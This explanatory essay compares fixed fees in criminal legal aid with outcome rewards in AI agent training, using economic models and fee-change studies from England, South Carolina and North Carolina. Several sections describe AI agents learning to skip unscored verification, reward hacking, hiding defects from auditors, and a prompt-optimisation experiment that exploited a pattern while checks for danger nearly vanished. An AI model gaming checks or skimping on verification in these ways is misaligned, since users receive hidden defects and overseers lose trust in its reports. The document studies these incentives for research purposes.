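# Fixed fees in legal aid and outcome rewards for AI agents: the evidence on skipped work

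## How fixed fees and outcome rewards work

Legal aid is legal help that the state pays for when a person cannot afford a lawyer. It usually provides a defence lawyer in criminal cases, and in Britain and many other countries it also covers civil matters such as evictions and custody disputes. Many schemes pay the lawyer a fixed fee per case, however many hours the lawyer works. Critics have suspected for decades that lawyers on such fees skip work their clients need. Developers of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have a related worry. They often train an agent by rewarding it when its final result passes a check, and some of the work a careful person would do may not show in that result.

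### Payer, lawyer and client

In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the US Supreme Court required states to appoint a lawyer for anyone who faces a felony charge (a serious crime) and cannot afford one. The Court let the states choose the method, and most of them passed at least part of the job to their counties. About 80% of accused people cannot afford a lawyer, according to Primus (2023) in *The Problematic Structure of Indigent Defense Delivery*. Some places employ salaried public defenders, but more counties rely on private lawyers, and the argument over fixed fees is about these private lawyers.

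Someone who hires a lawyer privately chooses the lawyer, pays the bill and lives with the result. In legal aid, a county, state office or legal aid board pays, but the client lives with the result and often doesn't choose the lawyer. *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense* (Lee, 2021) reports that North Carolina courts assign each case to the next lawyer on a list, in strict rotation. The payer sees a claim form and a closed file, but not what the lawyer and client discussed in the cell or whether anyone watched the police video. This leaves room for effort shading, which means doing less work than the client would want where the payer can't see the difference.

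### Ways of paying the lawyer

North Carolina lawyers on hourly pay record their time in six-minute units and claim for time spent in court, waiting there and preparing. The rate depends on the most serious original charge, and it stays the same if the lawyer gets that charge reduced, so that a good result does not cut the lawyer's pay. Hourly pay can encourage lawyers to pad their hours, and the D.C. Bar's commentary on fees warns them not to exploit hourly charges "by using wasteful procedures". The payer also cannot know in advance what a year of cases will cost, and North Carolina's legislature ordered a trial of fixed fees in 2016 partly to make spending more predictable.

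Under a fixed fee, a lawyer earns the money when the case ends. Primus lists flat rates for a misdemeanour (a less serious crime) of $180 in New Mexico, $375 in Missouri and $400 in Florida. The Scottish Legal Aid Board describes its fixed payments as a "rate for the job" with some "swings and roundabouts", a British phrase for losses that are offset by gains elsewhere. The lawyer earns more than the work is worth on light cases and less on heavy ones, and should come out about even over a year. This is a reasonable way to pay lawyers, provided they still do the work that heavy cases need.

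Some American contracts pay by the event instead, for example $200 for a guilty plea and $500 for a trial. A lawyer can then earn more when the client does worse. In one Michigan jurisdiction that Primus describes, a lawyer earned $50 if the lower court dismissed the case early, but $460 or $800 if it went on to the higher court as a felony.

A third arrangement pays one sum for a period, usually a year, however many cases arrive. Lee cites an estimate that this is the most common way of providing defence lawyers to the poor in the United States. CalMatters' *The Walmart of Public Defense* (2025) reported that nearly half of California's counties pay private lawyers and firms for this work, and that most of those counties use such contracts. Americans call both this and the per-case fee a "flat fee", and the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 690* (2026) puts both under one definition.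 Both reward lawyers for finishing cases quickly, but a per-case fee rewards taking more cases while a yearly sum rewards taking fewer, although a lawyer paid a yearly sum may have little control over how many the county sends.

Payers can add an exceptional-case clause to a fixed fee, which lets unusually heavy cases move to hourly pay. In North Carolina's trial, a lawyer could petition a judge for hourly pay when a case took far more time than usual. Scotland grants such cases "exceptional case status". In the 1990s England and Wales used a stepped version in magistrates' courts, which handle less serious crime. For a guilty plea outside London, a solicitor whose work came to no more than £261 at hourly rates received £140. For work between £261 and £451 the fee was £336, and above £451 the solicitor received hourly pay. Extra work within either fixed-fee band earned nothing, but work that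 took a case past £261 raised the fee by £196.

### Guilty pleas and the three suspected effects

A defendant who pleads guilty admits the charge in court, and the case goes straight to sentencing without a trial. Well over nine in ten convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas. Prosecutors offer a lesser charge or a shorter sentence in return, and English judges take up to a third off the sentence for a plea at the first opportunity. A person in jail awaiting trial may get home sooner by pleading guilty than by waiting for a trial, even one they would win. Pleading guilty is often good advice because the evidence is strong, so a high plea rate proves little about the lawyers. But a plea is also the quickest way for a lawyer to close a case. The blog post *CalMatters does deep dive into flat-fee contracts for indigent defense* (2025) quotes CalMatters' reporting that lawyers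 on a flat-fee contract in San Benito County, California, averaged one jury trial for every 1,500 cases.

Critics of fixed fees suspect that lawyers paid this way work fewer hours, steer clients into pleading guilty sooner, and stop checking the prosecution's evidence. They reason that extra hours on a case earn the lawyer nothing more, that a lawyer with a private practice can sell those hours to someone else, and that an early plea saves the most hours.

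Checking evidence can cost a lawyer money as well as unpaid time. It means finding witnesses, watching footage, visiting the scene, and often hiring an investigator. The Wren Collective, a nonprofit group that campaigns against flat fees, has pointed out that in many California counties the lump sum has to cover the investigator too, so hiring one reduces the lawyer's pay. A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 requires counties to set aside separate money for investigators in contracts from 2028. *These two new California laws seek to fix problems with public defense* (Rubin, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor wanted to spare lawyers a choice between their take-home pay and an investigator. The law bans flat and per-case fees only where the defendant faces death or life without parole. The bill's findings list Idaho, Michigan, Nevada, South Dakota and Washington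 as states that have outlawed such arrangements.

Campaigners' figures are striking but hard to interpret. The Wren Collective's *Contracted to Fail* (2026) describes a contract lawyer in Kings County, California, who had 593 cases in 2025 and logged an average of 27.4 hours a week. Assuming six weeks off, as the group does, that is a little over two hours a case. The logs may be incomplete, since the lawyer's pay does not depend on them. In a sample of 1,999 closed cases from Butte County, privately paid lawyers filed motions (formal requests to the judge, for example to exclude evidence) in 5.9% of cases and appointed lawyers in 2.3%. But people who can pay for a lawyer may face different charges, and their lawyers may differ in ways other than how they are paid.

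The fees in these examples are usually low as well as fixed, which makes it hard to tell which feature leads lawyers to cut corners. Primus notes that lawyers on hourly pay face the same temptation once they reach a low cap on what they can claim. A lawyer with 600 cases would cut corners under almost any form of pay. Isolating the effect of a fixed fee requires changing the form of payment while keeping the amount roughly steady. North Carolina came close to doing this because officials based the new fees on the average hours lawyers had spent on each type of case.

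Even attentive clients rarely notice skipped checking, because it leaves no trace in the file and most clients have no second defence to compare with their own. Suppose a neighbour saw the arrest and would have contradicted the police. If the lawyer never speaks to the neighbour, the file looks just like one from a case with no such witness, and both cases may end in the same plea. The plea also avoids a trial, where the omission might have come out. This is a thoroughness shortfall, meaning that nobody did some of the checking the case needed and the finished result does not reveal the omission.

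Some clients do complain. Defendants in several California counties told CalMatters (2026) that they felt pressured to accept plea deals. In Amador County, according to the Wren Collective, clients tried to dismiss their lawyers more often than the lawyers asked for an investigator. But a client who resents a two-minute meeting may not know what a longer one would have turned up.

### How an AI agent earns its reward

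Current AI agents are language models that can also use tools, for example to open files, run commands or search the web. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text. Developers train agents further through reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a checker scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make behaviour that scored well more likely. The checker may be an automated test, another model or a person.

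An AI agent might be asked to fix a software bug, with automated tests checking the result. Suppose it makes sixteen attempts and four pass. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.25. One common procedure subtracts that average from each score, so each pass counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. It then makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely and the steps in the failing attempts less likely. If the agent also read the other files that rely on the repaired code in one of the passing attempts, to see whether the repair would break them, that attempt would still count for +0.75, the same as the three that skipped this check.

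A score of this kind is an outcome reward, a training signal based on the final result rather than the steps that led to it. It can encourage careful work. If reading the other files makes the tests more likely to pass, training over many tasks will lead the agent to read them more often. But checks that don't help the tests pass add nothing to the reward, even if the user would have wanted them.

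Developers can also use a process reward, which trains the agent on its intermediate steps. A grader might mark each line of a mathematical argument, or give the agent credit for reproducing a fault before trying to repair it. Someone has to decide what counts as a good step, and grading steps costs more than running a test. The agent may also learn to produce steps that only look diligent. Hourly pay has a similar flaw, since a lawyer can record hours that did the client no good, but it is based on time rather than on someone's judgement of the steps.

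Many developers add a penalty for length or cost, because long attempts are slow and expensive. In its simplest form the reward becomes

R = r − λc

where r is the checker's score, c is the amount of text, tool use or money that the attempt took, and λ is the price the developer puts on each unit. If λ is 0.01 per use of a tool, ten extra checks cost 0.1. With a checker that scores only 0 or 1, those checks pay for themselves only if they raise the chance of passing by more than ten percentage points. A check that protects the user from something the tests do not cover always lowers the reward.

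### Where the comparison starts and where it is loose

A fixed fee and an outcome reward both come at the end of the work, with no separate payment or reward for each step. If the result does not reveal that a check was skipped, the lawyer or agent loses nothing by skipping it.

A lawyer on a fixed fee gets the same money for closing a case whether the client is acquitted or convicted, whereas an outcome reward depends on a measured result, so an agent whose repair fails the tests gets nothing. An outcome reward is closer to a contingent fee, which depends on how the case turns out. Lawyers may generally charge contingent fees in civil cases, but most US states forbid them in criminal defence, following Rule 1.5(d)(2) of the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, which Lee cites. The studies of fixed fees in criminal legal aid therefore cover lawyers whose pay doesn't depend on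 winning.

The history of that ban still has some bearing on AI. Lushing (1991), in *The Fall and Rise of the Criminal Contingent Fee*, found no such ban in the Association's ethics canons of 1908 and dates it to 1969, although courts had refused to enforce some such agreements long before. In 1897 the Ohio Supreme Court threw out a lawyer's contract to prevent a client's indictment because of its "corrupting tendency", without asking for proof that the lawyer had done anything improper. In 1959 a Pennsylvania court refused to uphold a contingent fee for winning a murderer's pardon, citing the danger of corrupting justice. Lushing argues for repeal and thinks these cases are weak support for a general ban, since the judges objected largely to what the lawyers had promised to bring about. Still, the judges feared what AI researchers call reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a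 way that defeats the purpose of the task. Contingent fees would also have the opposite effect to fixed fees on plea deals, because a lawyer who gets paid only for an acquittal loses the fee by recommending even a very good one.

Lawyers and AI agents also differ in what they gain by skipping work. A lawyer who spends an hour less on a legal aid client can use it for other paid work or free time. An agent has no other use for the time, so under an outcome reward alone it gains nothing from either skipping or running a check that looks useless. A penalty on length or cost gives it a reason to skip the check, putting it in a position somewhat like that of the California lawyer who pays for the investigator out of the fee.

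Lawyers know how they are paid, and they weigh the money against professional duty, reputation and concern for the client. Lee notes that public service is a leading reason many of them take legal aid work, so the effect of a fixed fee is hard to predict from the fee alone. An agent's reward, by contrast, shapes its behavior during training. The agent may then keep a habit of skipping checks on tasks that nobody scores, even if it doesn't want the reward or know about it.

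Fixed fees and outcome rewards are most alike when the checker tests whether the work was completed but not how well it was done. Suppose a firm trains an agent to review two hundred contracts for risky terms, and the checker confirms only that the report has an entry for each contract. The agent earns the same reward whether it reads each contract to the end or stops at the first page, much as a lawyer can claim the fixed fee for a closed case whether or not they interviewed the witnesses.

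## What incentive theory predicts

Economists work out how much effort a person would choose under each kind of pay. Lee built a small model of this choice for North Carolina's lawyers, and it shows why a fixed fee should affect some lawyers far more than others.

### How much a lawyer works

The lawyer in the model chooses an amount of effort, e, for one case. She cares about her income and about what happens to the client, and effort costs her something. The number t, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on the client, and 1 − t is the weight she puts on money. Her payoff is

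(1 − t) × income + t·X(e) − g·e²/2

X(e) is the client's outcome, where higher is better. More effort improves it, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. The last term is the burden of effort on the lawyer, which rises faster the more she does. A more able lawyer has a lower g.

Under hourly pay her income is w·H(e), where w is the hourly rate and H(e) is the number of hours that effort e takes. She keeps adding effort until one more unit costs her exactly what it brings in:

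(1 − t)·w·H′(e) + t·X′(e) = g·e

The prime means "the gain from one more unit of effort". Under a fixed fee her income is the same whatever she does, so the money term disappears:

t·X′(e) = g·e

Suppose that H(e) = e, so that a unit of effort is an hour, and that X(e) = 10e − e²/2, w = 5 and g = 1. One more hour then improves the client's outcome by 10 − e. Under hourly pay the condition becomes 5(1 − t) + t(10 − e) = e, and under a fixed fee it becomes t(10 − e) = e. Here is what two lawyers would do, one who cares mostly about money and one who cares mostly about the client:

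| Weight on the client (t) | Effort, hourly pay | Effort, fixed fee | Client's outcome, hourly pay | Client's outcome, fixed fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.67 | 37.5 | 15.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4.44 | 37.5 | 34.6 |

Under a fixed fee, the first lawyer cuts her effort by two thirds and the second by a ninth. On hourly pay, both worked five hours, so nobody could have told them apart by their hours. They tied exactly because, with these numbers, another hour at that point is worth 5 to the lawyer in pay and 5 to the client, so how each lawyer weighs the two makes no difference. At a wage of 3, they would work 3.67 and 4.78 hours. At a wage of 8, the first would work 7 hours, which is too many because past five hours the extra benefit to the client is smaller than the cost of the work.

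The second condition does not depend on the size of the fixed fee. If the model is right, doubling a low fee would attract more lawyers without making any of them more thorough. But the model covers only one case at a time, and a better-paid lawyer might take fewer cases and so have more time for each.

Lee also assumes that a lawyer must put in a minimum level of effort to stay on the court's appointment list. Under a fixed fee, a lawyer with t = 0 does only that minimum. If officials could enforce a minimum of three hours, the first lawyer in the table would go from 1.67 hours to 3, and the second lawyer's hours would not change.

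The model also assumes that every hour of effort helps the client, which is not true when a lawyer pads bills. When that lawyer moves to a fixed fee, recorded hours fall but the client loses nothing, so a drop in hours is weaker evidence of harm than it looks.

### Which tasks get the effort

Lee's lawyer decides how much to work, but a real lawyer also decides what to work on. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the payer can measure. One example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests cover basic skills but miss things like curiosity and creative thinking. Teachers have limited attention, so a bonus for test scores draws some of it away from what the tests miss. The bonus can also encourage cheating. They cite a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 after giving her geography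 classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

In their model, whether a bonus for the measured task is worth paying depends on

B₁ − s·B₂

where B₁ is the value to the payer of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and s is how much unmeasured work the person drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose B₁ is 6 and B₂ is 10. If s is 0.5, the result is 1 and a small bonus helps. If s is 0.7, the result is −1, and the payer does better with no bonus, even if the measured task is useful and the measurement is perfect. Sometimes s is negative, because doing one task makes the other easier. A lawyer who prepares for a hearing has to read the evidence anyway, and rewarding the hearing would then encourage the reading too.

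Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed that a fixed wage can be the best form of pay. Their example is a building contractor whose care and courtesy the homeowner values but can't measure. A bonus for finishing on time would shift the contractor's effort away from both. They assume people are willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and to divide it among tasks as the employer asks.

A fixed fee per case in legal aid works like a piece rate in a factory, because a lawyer who closes twice as many cases earns twice as much. Holmstrom and Milgrom expected piece rates to damage quality unless somebody monitored it, so their argument for fixed wages is not a defence of fixed fees. A public defender's salary is much closer to the fixed wage they had in mind.

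They proposed two other remedies for work that is hard to measure. An employer can restrict outside work. Public defenders' offices usually do this by barring their lawyers from private cases, while most lawyers on fixed fees have a private practice competing for their time. An employer can also split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. California's separate funding for investigators follows similar reasoning. Evidence from legal aid gives the theory some support. *Standard fees for legal aid* (Fenn, Gray and Rickman, 2007) found that after England and Wales introduced standard fees for part of lawyers' work, lawyers shifted between types of work much as the theory predicts.

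### Services the buyer cannot judge

Some services are hard to judge even after the buyer has received them. Economists call these credence goods, and the usual examples are car repairs and medical treatment. A driver knows a repair failed if the car still won't start, but can't tell from a car that runs well whether it needed the new gearbox. Legal defence is even harder to judge, because even a bad result rarely reveals skipped work.

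Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, set up a laboratory market with 936 students, half as sellers and half as customers. In each of 16 rounds, a customer had an even chance of needing a major or a minor treatment, and only the seller could find out which. The major treatment cost the seller 6 points and the minor one 2. An adequate treatment was worth 10 points to the customer and an inadequate one nothing. In the basic version, the seller could provide the minor treatment and still charge for the major one. Once the customer had agreed to buy, the seller was therefore in a similar position to a lawyer on a fixed fee, because skimping saved 4 points and carried no penalty in that round.

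Customers bought in 45% of cases, though they would have expected to be cheated and stayed away if every seller were selfish. Sellers gave the minor treatment to 53% of the buyers who needed the major one. Thirteen of the 48 sellers always provided the minor treatment and charged for the major one, while 27% gave the right treatment in every round. In terms of Lee's model, the students seem to have differed a great deal in t.

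In another version, sellers had to charge for the treatment they provided. This didn't help, and undertreatment was 60% because of the prices that sellers chose. The most common pair was 6 points for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one, which left a profit of 4 on the first and only 2 on the second. A payer who offers a slightly higher fee for difficult cases could have the same problem if the extra work costs more than the extra fee.

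Letting customers recognise sellers from earlier rounds, or choose between them, did not reduce undertreatment in the basic version of the experiment either. With a liability rule, people achieved 84% of the possible gains from trade, up from 18% without it. But the rule in this experiment made inadequate treatment impossible, whereas a client suing a negligent lawyer has to discover the mistake and prove it.

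Real lawyers might do better or worse than these students. The students earned about €14 each and owed their customers no professional duty. But their customers learned after every round whether the treatment had worked, and they were much less likely to buy in the next round if a seller had just undertreated them. Legal aid clients usually get no such feedback and often can't choose another lawyer.

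### Plea offers and future cases

Schwall (2017), in *A Study of How Different Incentive Systems Can Impact Criminal Defense*, added a prosecutor to the problem. The prosecutor offers a sentence in return for a guilty plea. The defence lawyer either accepts it, which takes no further work, or prepares for a trial. Schwall assumes that the client follows the lawyer's advice. The lawyer again gives some weight t to the client and the rest to money, and the longest sentence the lawyer would accept is

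fixed fee: θ·x + C·(1 − t)/t

hourly pay: θ·x − (W − C)·(1 − t)/t

Here x is the sentence after a conviction at trial, θ is the chance of conviction, C is what the trial work costs the lawyer, and W is the hourly pay for that work. θ falls as the lawyer works harder.

In a case with x = 60 months and t = 0.5, a lawyer on a fixed fee would prepare lightly for trial, at a cost of 2 (the lawyer's costs and pay are measured on the same scale as the client's months). The chance of conviction would be 55% and the expected sentence from a trial 33 months, but the lawyer would accept a plea deal of up to 35 months to avoid the work. On hourly pay, the lawyer would prepare more, at a cost of 8 and for pay of 12. This would lower the chance of conviction to 50% and the expected sentence to 30 months, and the lawyer would accept a plea deal of no more than 26 months.

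The hourly lawyer gets the client a better expected result at trial, but would turn down a 28-month deal even though it beats the 30 months expected there. Neither form of pay makes the lawyer's advice match the client's interests. Taken literally, the model also predicts that the hourly lawyer's case will go to trial, because a prosecutor who expects 30 months from a trial has no reason to offer 26. Schwall leaves out the prosecutor's wish to avoid trials, which in practice is a major reason for plea deals.

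In November 2012, South Carolina began replacing hourly pay with a fee of $900 per case, and random assignment with one-year contracts for which lawyers had to reapply. Schwall therefore added the prospect of future cases to the model. If preparing thoroughly improved a fixed-fee lawyer's chance of another contract, and that improvement were worth 12 to the lawyer, he or she would prepare as thoroughly as an hourly lawyer and accept the same maximum of 26 months. If the improvement were worth 5, the lawyer would still prepare thoroughly but would accept up to 33 months. If it were worth less than 3, the lawyer would not do the extra preparation.

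The prospect of future contracts can offset a fixed fee's incentive to skip work only if the people awarding the contracts can recognise good work. Much of a defence lawyer's work happens in private, and Schwall suggests that lawyers might concentrate on results that look good, such as a less serious charge with the same sentence. Schwall found no clear change in sentences, which could mean that the two incentives offset each other or that lawyers paid little attention to either.

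### When checking pays for an AI agent

An AI agent that has finished a task can hand in the result or verify it first. Suppose unverified work has a hidden defect 10% of the time and the checker catches 20% of these defects. A result that passes earns a reward of 1. Verifying always removes any defect, but the extra steps reduce the reward by 0.03.

Without verification, the agent loses its reward to a hidden defect in 2% of attempts (0.1 × 0.2). Verifying therefore gains 0.02 of a reward per task but loses 0.03, so training will tend to make it less common. Over a thousand tasks, verifying everything would save 20 rewards and lose 30. It would also spare users 80 defects that would otherwise go undetected, but those don't affect the reward.

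Verifying also takes extra work on every attempt but benefits the agent in only one attempt in fifty. If an agent makes sixteen attempts at a task and verifies none of them, there is a 72% chance that the checker catches no hidden defect in any of them.

Audits can make verifying worthwhile for the agent. Suppose the developer fully audits a random share q of the results that passed the checker, finds every defect and takes back the reward. The agent then gains 0.02 + 0.08q from verifying, which exceeds 0.03 once q is above 12.5%. If the agent also loses four further rewards for each defect found, the gain is 0.02 + 0.4q, which exceeds 0.03 once q is above 2.5%. This further penalty works like the lost contract in Schwall's model, because the agent loses more than it earned on the task.

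These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Audit share needed, reward taken back | Audit share needed, four further rewards lost |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Audits find only half the defects | 25% | 5% |
| Verifying removes only half the defects | 50% | 10% |
| Only 2% of unverified results have a defect | No share is enough | 32.5% |

Rare defects are the hardest to deal with through audits and penalties. They may also be the most serious, but the agent's incentives don't account for the harm to the user unless the developer sets the penalty to reflect it. With very large penalties, an auditor's mistake does more damage, and the agent may learn to hide defects from auditors.

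### What makes checking costly for an agent

An AI agent doesn't get tired or need an income, so without the 0.03 penalty in the example, verifying would gain 0.02 and training would slightly encourage it. The comparison with fixed fees therefore depends on whether developers penalize extra work.

The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes length penalties as a primary strategy for making reasoning models more efficient. In the simplest version, a short correct answer always scores higher than a long correct one. Other versions relax the penalty on difficult questions or when accuracy falls. Relaxing the penalty protects reasoning that helps the model get the measured answer right, but not checks that the measure doesn't cover.

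The penalty for an extra check can also depend on how long the other correct answers are. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a correct answer 1 point, a wrong one 0, and one that exceeds the length limit −1. It then raises or lowers a correct answer's score according to how its length compares with the other correct answers to the same question, relative to how much their lengths vary. When the others are all about equally long, even a brief extra check can lower the score substantially. If the check takes the answer over the limit, the answer scores less than a wrong one within the limit.

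There is good evidence that models often reason more than they need to. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticises penalties on whole answers because they can't separate essential steps from redundant ones. Its alternative puts most of the penalty on steps that do little to raise the model's probability of giving the correct answer. This cut reasoning length by 64.3% on average and improved accuracy by 5.7%. But a step that confirms an already correct answer may barely change that probability, so the method could still discourage verification.

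Cutting too much reasoning lowers the score. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a model could still get correct answers after a 90% cut in reasoning, but that accuracy collapsed once answers became too short. A developer would notice that collapse, but if the agent stopped making checks that never affected the score, the developer would see only shorter answers.

A fixed limit on computation creates a cost even without a penalty, because work on one thing leaves less for another. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to an agent in this position. Their formula looks much like Lee's. If v is the value of some aspect of quality to the user and r is the checker's reward for it, the agent behaves as if it gave that aspect a weight of

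(1 − t)·r + t·v if the checker scores it

t·v if the checker does not

Suppose there are two aspects, the checker scores only one, v and r are both 1, and quality rises with the square root of effort. The user would want the agent to divide its effort equally. An agent with t = 0.2 would spend about 4% of its effort on the unscored aspect, and one with t = 0.8 would spend 39%.

Wang and Huang conclude that any optimised agent will neglect unscored qualities to some extent, whatever training method the developer uses. This is too strong as a general rule because their model assumes the agent always uses its whole budget, which excludes agents that finish early with plenty left. They also accept that the problem shrinks when the same work improves both scored and unscored qualities, and that their result doesn't apply when the checker covers everything.

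They expect the problem to get worse as agents gain tools, because tools can go wrong in combination. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so the work of testing every pair grows faster than the number of tools. But many of those pairs may hardly matter, and the number of untested pairs is a poor guide to how much harm they could do.

### Habits in place of motivation

The lawyer in Lee's account weighs costs against benefits, but an AI agent can learn in training to skip checks without making this calculation. Wang and Huang therefore claim only that agents act as if they were maximising a payoff.

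For an agent, t can stand for habits of care from other parts of its training. Even a weak habit could matter. In the verification example, if a defect that reaches the user does as much harm as losing five rewards, an agent that behaved as if it gave the user a weight of just under 3% would verify its work.

Some models do seem to have a habit of checking for danger even when it lowers their own payoff. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave models a choice between earning a reward of their own and paying to uncover a danger in another agent's task. Malenfant varied the cost of this check and the model's share of the team's reward, which set an exact point above which checking raised the model's own payoff. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never checked just below that point and always checked just above it. Anthropic's Fable 5 understood the payoffs perfectly but still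 checked in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff. Claude Opus 4.8, also from Anthropic, did so in 46.3%.

These models were responding to payoffs described in a prompt, which is different from being trained on them. Their behavior also depended on the setting. In a fuller version of the game, where the agents had to check, warn each other and act on the warnings, Fable 5 checked 55.6% of the time when checking did not reduce its payoff and 5.6% of the time when checking reduced it by 0.15. No single value of t would describe both results.

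Lee's model also treats t as fixed when the form of pay changes. An agent's habits are less stable, because training on the reward changes them. If verifying lowers expected reward by 0.03 and raises it by only 0.02, the habit will tend to weaken as training continues.

In another of Malenfant's experiments, an automated procedure repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a model called Muse Spark 1.1, without changing the model itself, to raise its score in the game. The team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which agents checked for danger fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the option that looked best was always the dangerous one, and the new instructions relied on that pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern, and to zero when the worst-looking option became the dangerous one. A developer looking only at the original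 scores would not have seen these failures.

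## Fee changes measured in court and billing records

Incentive theory predicts that lawyers will do less work per case when they move from hourly pay to a fixed fee, but it can't predict how much less or whether clients will suffer. Economists have tried to answer both questions by studying places where officials changed how lawyers were paid. Billing records show the hours lawyers claimed, and court records show pleas, convictions and sentences. Neither shows skipped checks directly, so researchers can only infer them from changes in hours, speed and results.

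### England and Wales, 1993

In 1993, England and Wales introduced stepped standard fees that covered part of a solicitor's work on a case, while the rest was still paid by the hour. Solicitors therefore had a reason to save time on some tasks in a case but not on others. Fenn and colleagues compared cases from before and after the change. They found a shift between types of work that fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. They also found that solicitors cut back on work that the fixed fee covered and that officials may have found hard to monitor. According to Schwall's summary, solicitors spent less time preparing cases, speaking in court and waiting there.

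Differences before and after a fee change may have other causes. If the police had started bringing simpler cases in 1993, for example, preparation time would have fallen however solicitors were paid. But simpler cases should reduce most kinds of work together, so they would not easily explain a shift from one kind to another. It is harder to rule out relabelling, because solicitors could have recorded more of the same work under headings still paid by the hour, without changing anything for the client.

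Fenn and colleagues did not study what happened to clients, so their results do not show whether the lost hours mattered. Some of those hours may have been of little use. An earlier study, *Professional Autonomy and the Cost of Legal Aid* (Gray, Rickman and Fenn, 1999), compared legal aid spending in different areas with changes in the demand for conveyancing, the legal work involved in buying and selling property. The researchers wanted to know whether lawyers respond to financial incentives unrelated to their clients' needs, and thought their results might help explain why legal aid spending was rising. If solicitors do more legal aid work when house sales slump, some of that work is for the solicitor's benefit, and clients might lose little without it.

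### South Carolina, 2012

Schwall studied results as well as hours. In South Carolina, salaried public defenders handle most legal aid cases. Private lawyers take cases mainly when the public defenders have a conflict of interest, for example because they already represent someone else accused of the same crime. These private lawyers earned $40 or $50 an hour outside court and $60 or $75 in court before the state switched to a fee of $900 per case. The new fee was about $100 more than the average bill had been, so the state did not reduce what it paid per case.

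Lawyers reported an average of 19.4 hours per case on hourly pay and 8.5 on the fixed fee. Part of the gap arose because the lawyers who won contracts under the new system had already reported fewer hours than their colleagues on hourly pay, averaging 17.2. Schwall found that hours fell by 48% when comparing each lawyer's cases under the two forms of pay and adjusting for the county and the seriousness of the charge. The fall was 33% from the year before the switch to the year after, and 41% with a method that gives less weight to very long cases.

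Lawyers on the fixed fee still had to report their hours, but officials no longer checked the figures closely, and some lawyers wrote down one hour for every case. Schwall dropped the one-hour reports, which probably removed about half of the fixed-fee cases, since a breakdown by type of charge covers 2,481 of them but the comparison of hours covers only 1,242. Including the one-hour reports would have made the fall larger. Some of the reports Schwall kept may be just as careless.

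Time in court is harder to falsify, because judges and clerks can see who is there. The share of cases with no court time rose from about 19% on hourly pay to almost 35% on fixed fees. After adjustment, lawyers were about 25% less likely to go to court, and those who went spent about 30% less time there. This is the best evidence from South Carolina that lawyers actually did less work. But court took up less than two hours of the average case even on hourly pay, so most of the fall in reported hours was in work that nobody else could see.

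Schwall collected case results for people arrested in 2012 or 2013 from the court web pages of the first ten of the state's 46 counties in alphabetical order. The study used difference-in-differences, comparing the change over time for clients of private lawyers, who had moved to the fixed fee, with the change over the same period for clients of public defenders, who stayed on salary. The average sentence fell by 4.6 months for private lawyers' clients and by 1.6 months for public defenders' clients, a difference of 3 months, or 2.8 months after adjustment. Sentences vary so much, though, that the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a reduction of more than nine months to an increase of almost four.

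Guilty pleas fell by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 3. The real uncertainty is greater, because the web pages don't record whether legal aid or the client paid a private lawyer. Schwall therefore had to treat every private lawyer's client as affected, including those who paid for their own defence, whose lawyers' fees had not changed. If half of the clients paid for themselves, the range for legal aid clients would be about twice as wide, from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 5. These results are consistent with either no harm or a moderate amount of it.

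Schwall also looked at 4,284 felony cases that ended in a plea deal and again found no clear overall change in sentences. Under the fixed fee, sentences were about 12% longer when the lawyer had got the charge reduced and about 11% shorter when the charge stayed the same. This pattern fits Schwall's idea that lawyers concentrate on results that look good, but neither difference was statistically significant.

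### North Carolina, 2017

Lee's study of North Carolina is much larger, and Lee found serious harm. The trial of fixed fees took place in the district courts, which mostly hear misdemeanours. The legislature asked for at least two counties with small caseloads, two with medium caseloads and two with large ones, and excluded the districts that contain Raleigh, Greensboro and Charlotte. Officials ranked the counties by how often clients avoided conviction and how often they were convicted of the most serious charge, then looked for counties in the middle of the ranking. They expected some lawyers to quit, so they tried to choose counties with enough lawyers to withstand this, according to the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services' *2017 Report on IDS Uniform Fee Schedule Pilot* (2017).

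The fees were based on past average hours and were $185 for most misdemeanours and $300 for drink-driving cases. Under hourly pay, the average payment for a non-traffic misdemeanour in the six pilot counties was $182.40, almost the same as the new fee, according to the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services' *Report on Model Fee Schedule* (2018).

Lee compared 19,605 cases in the pilot counties with 145,921 in 74 counties that kept hourly pay, a total of 165,526 from 2015 to 2019. They were all misdemeanour cases with a private lawyer whom the court had appointed. Lee adjusted for the charge, the defendant's age, race and sex, and lasting differences between counties and between lawyers. The changes in the pilot counties, relative to the others, were as follows:

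| Measure | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions | +4.7 percentage points | +11% |
| Guilty pleas | +4.7 percentage points | +12% |
| Cases dismissed | −4.0 percentage points | −8% |
| Incarceration | +4.6 percentage points | +37% |
| Hours reported per case | – | −11% |
| Time from first meeting to end of case | −27 days | −25% |
| Cases closed on the day of the first meeting | +4.3 percentage points | +36% |

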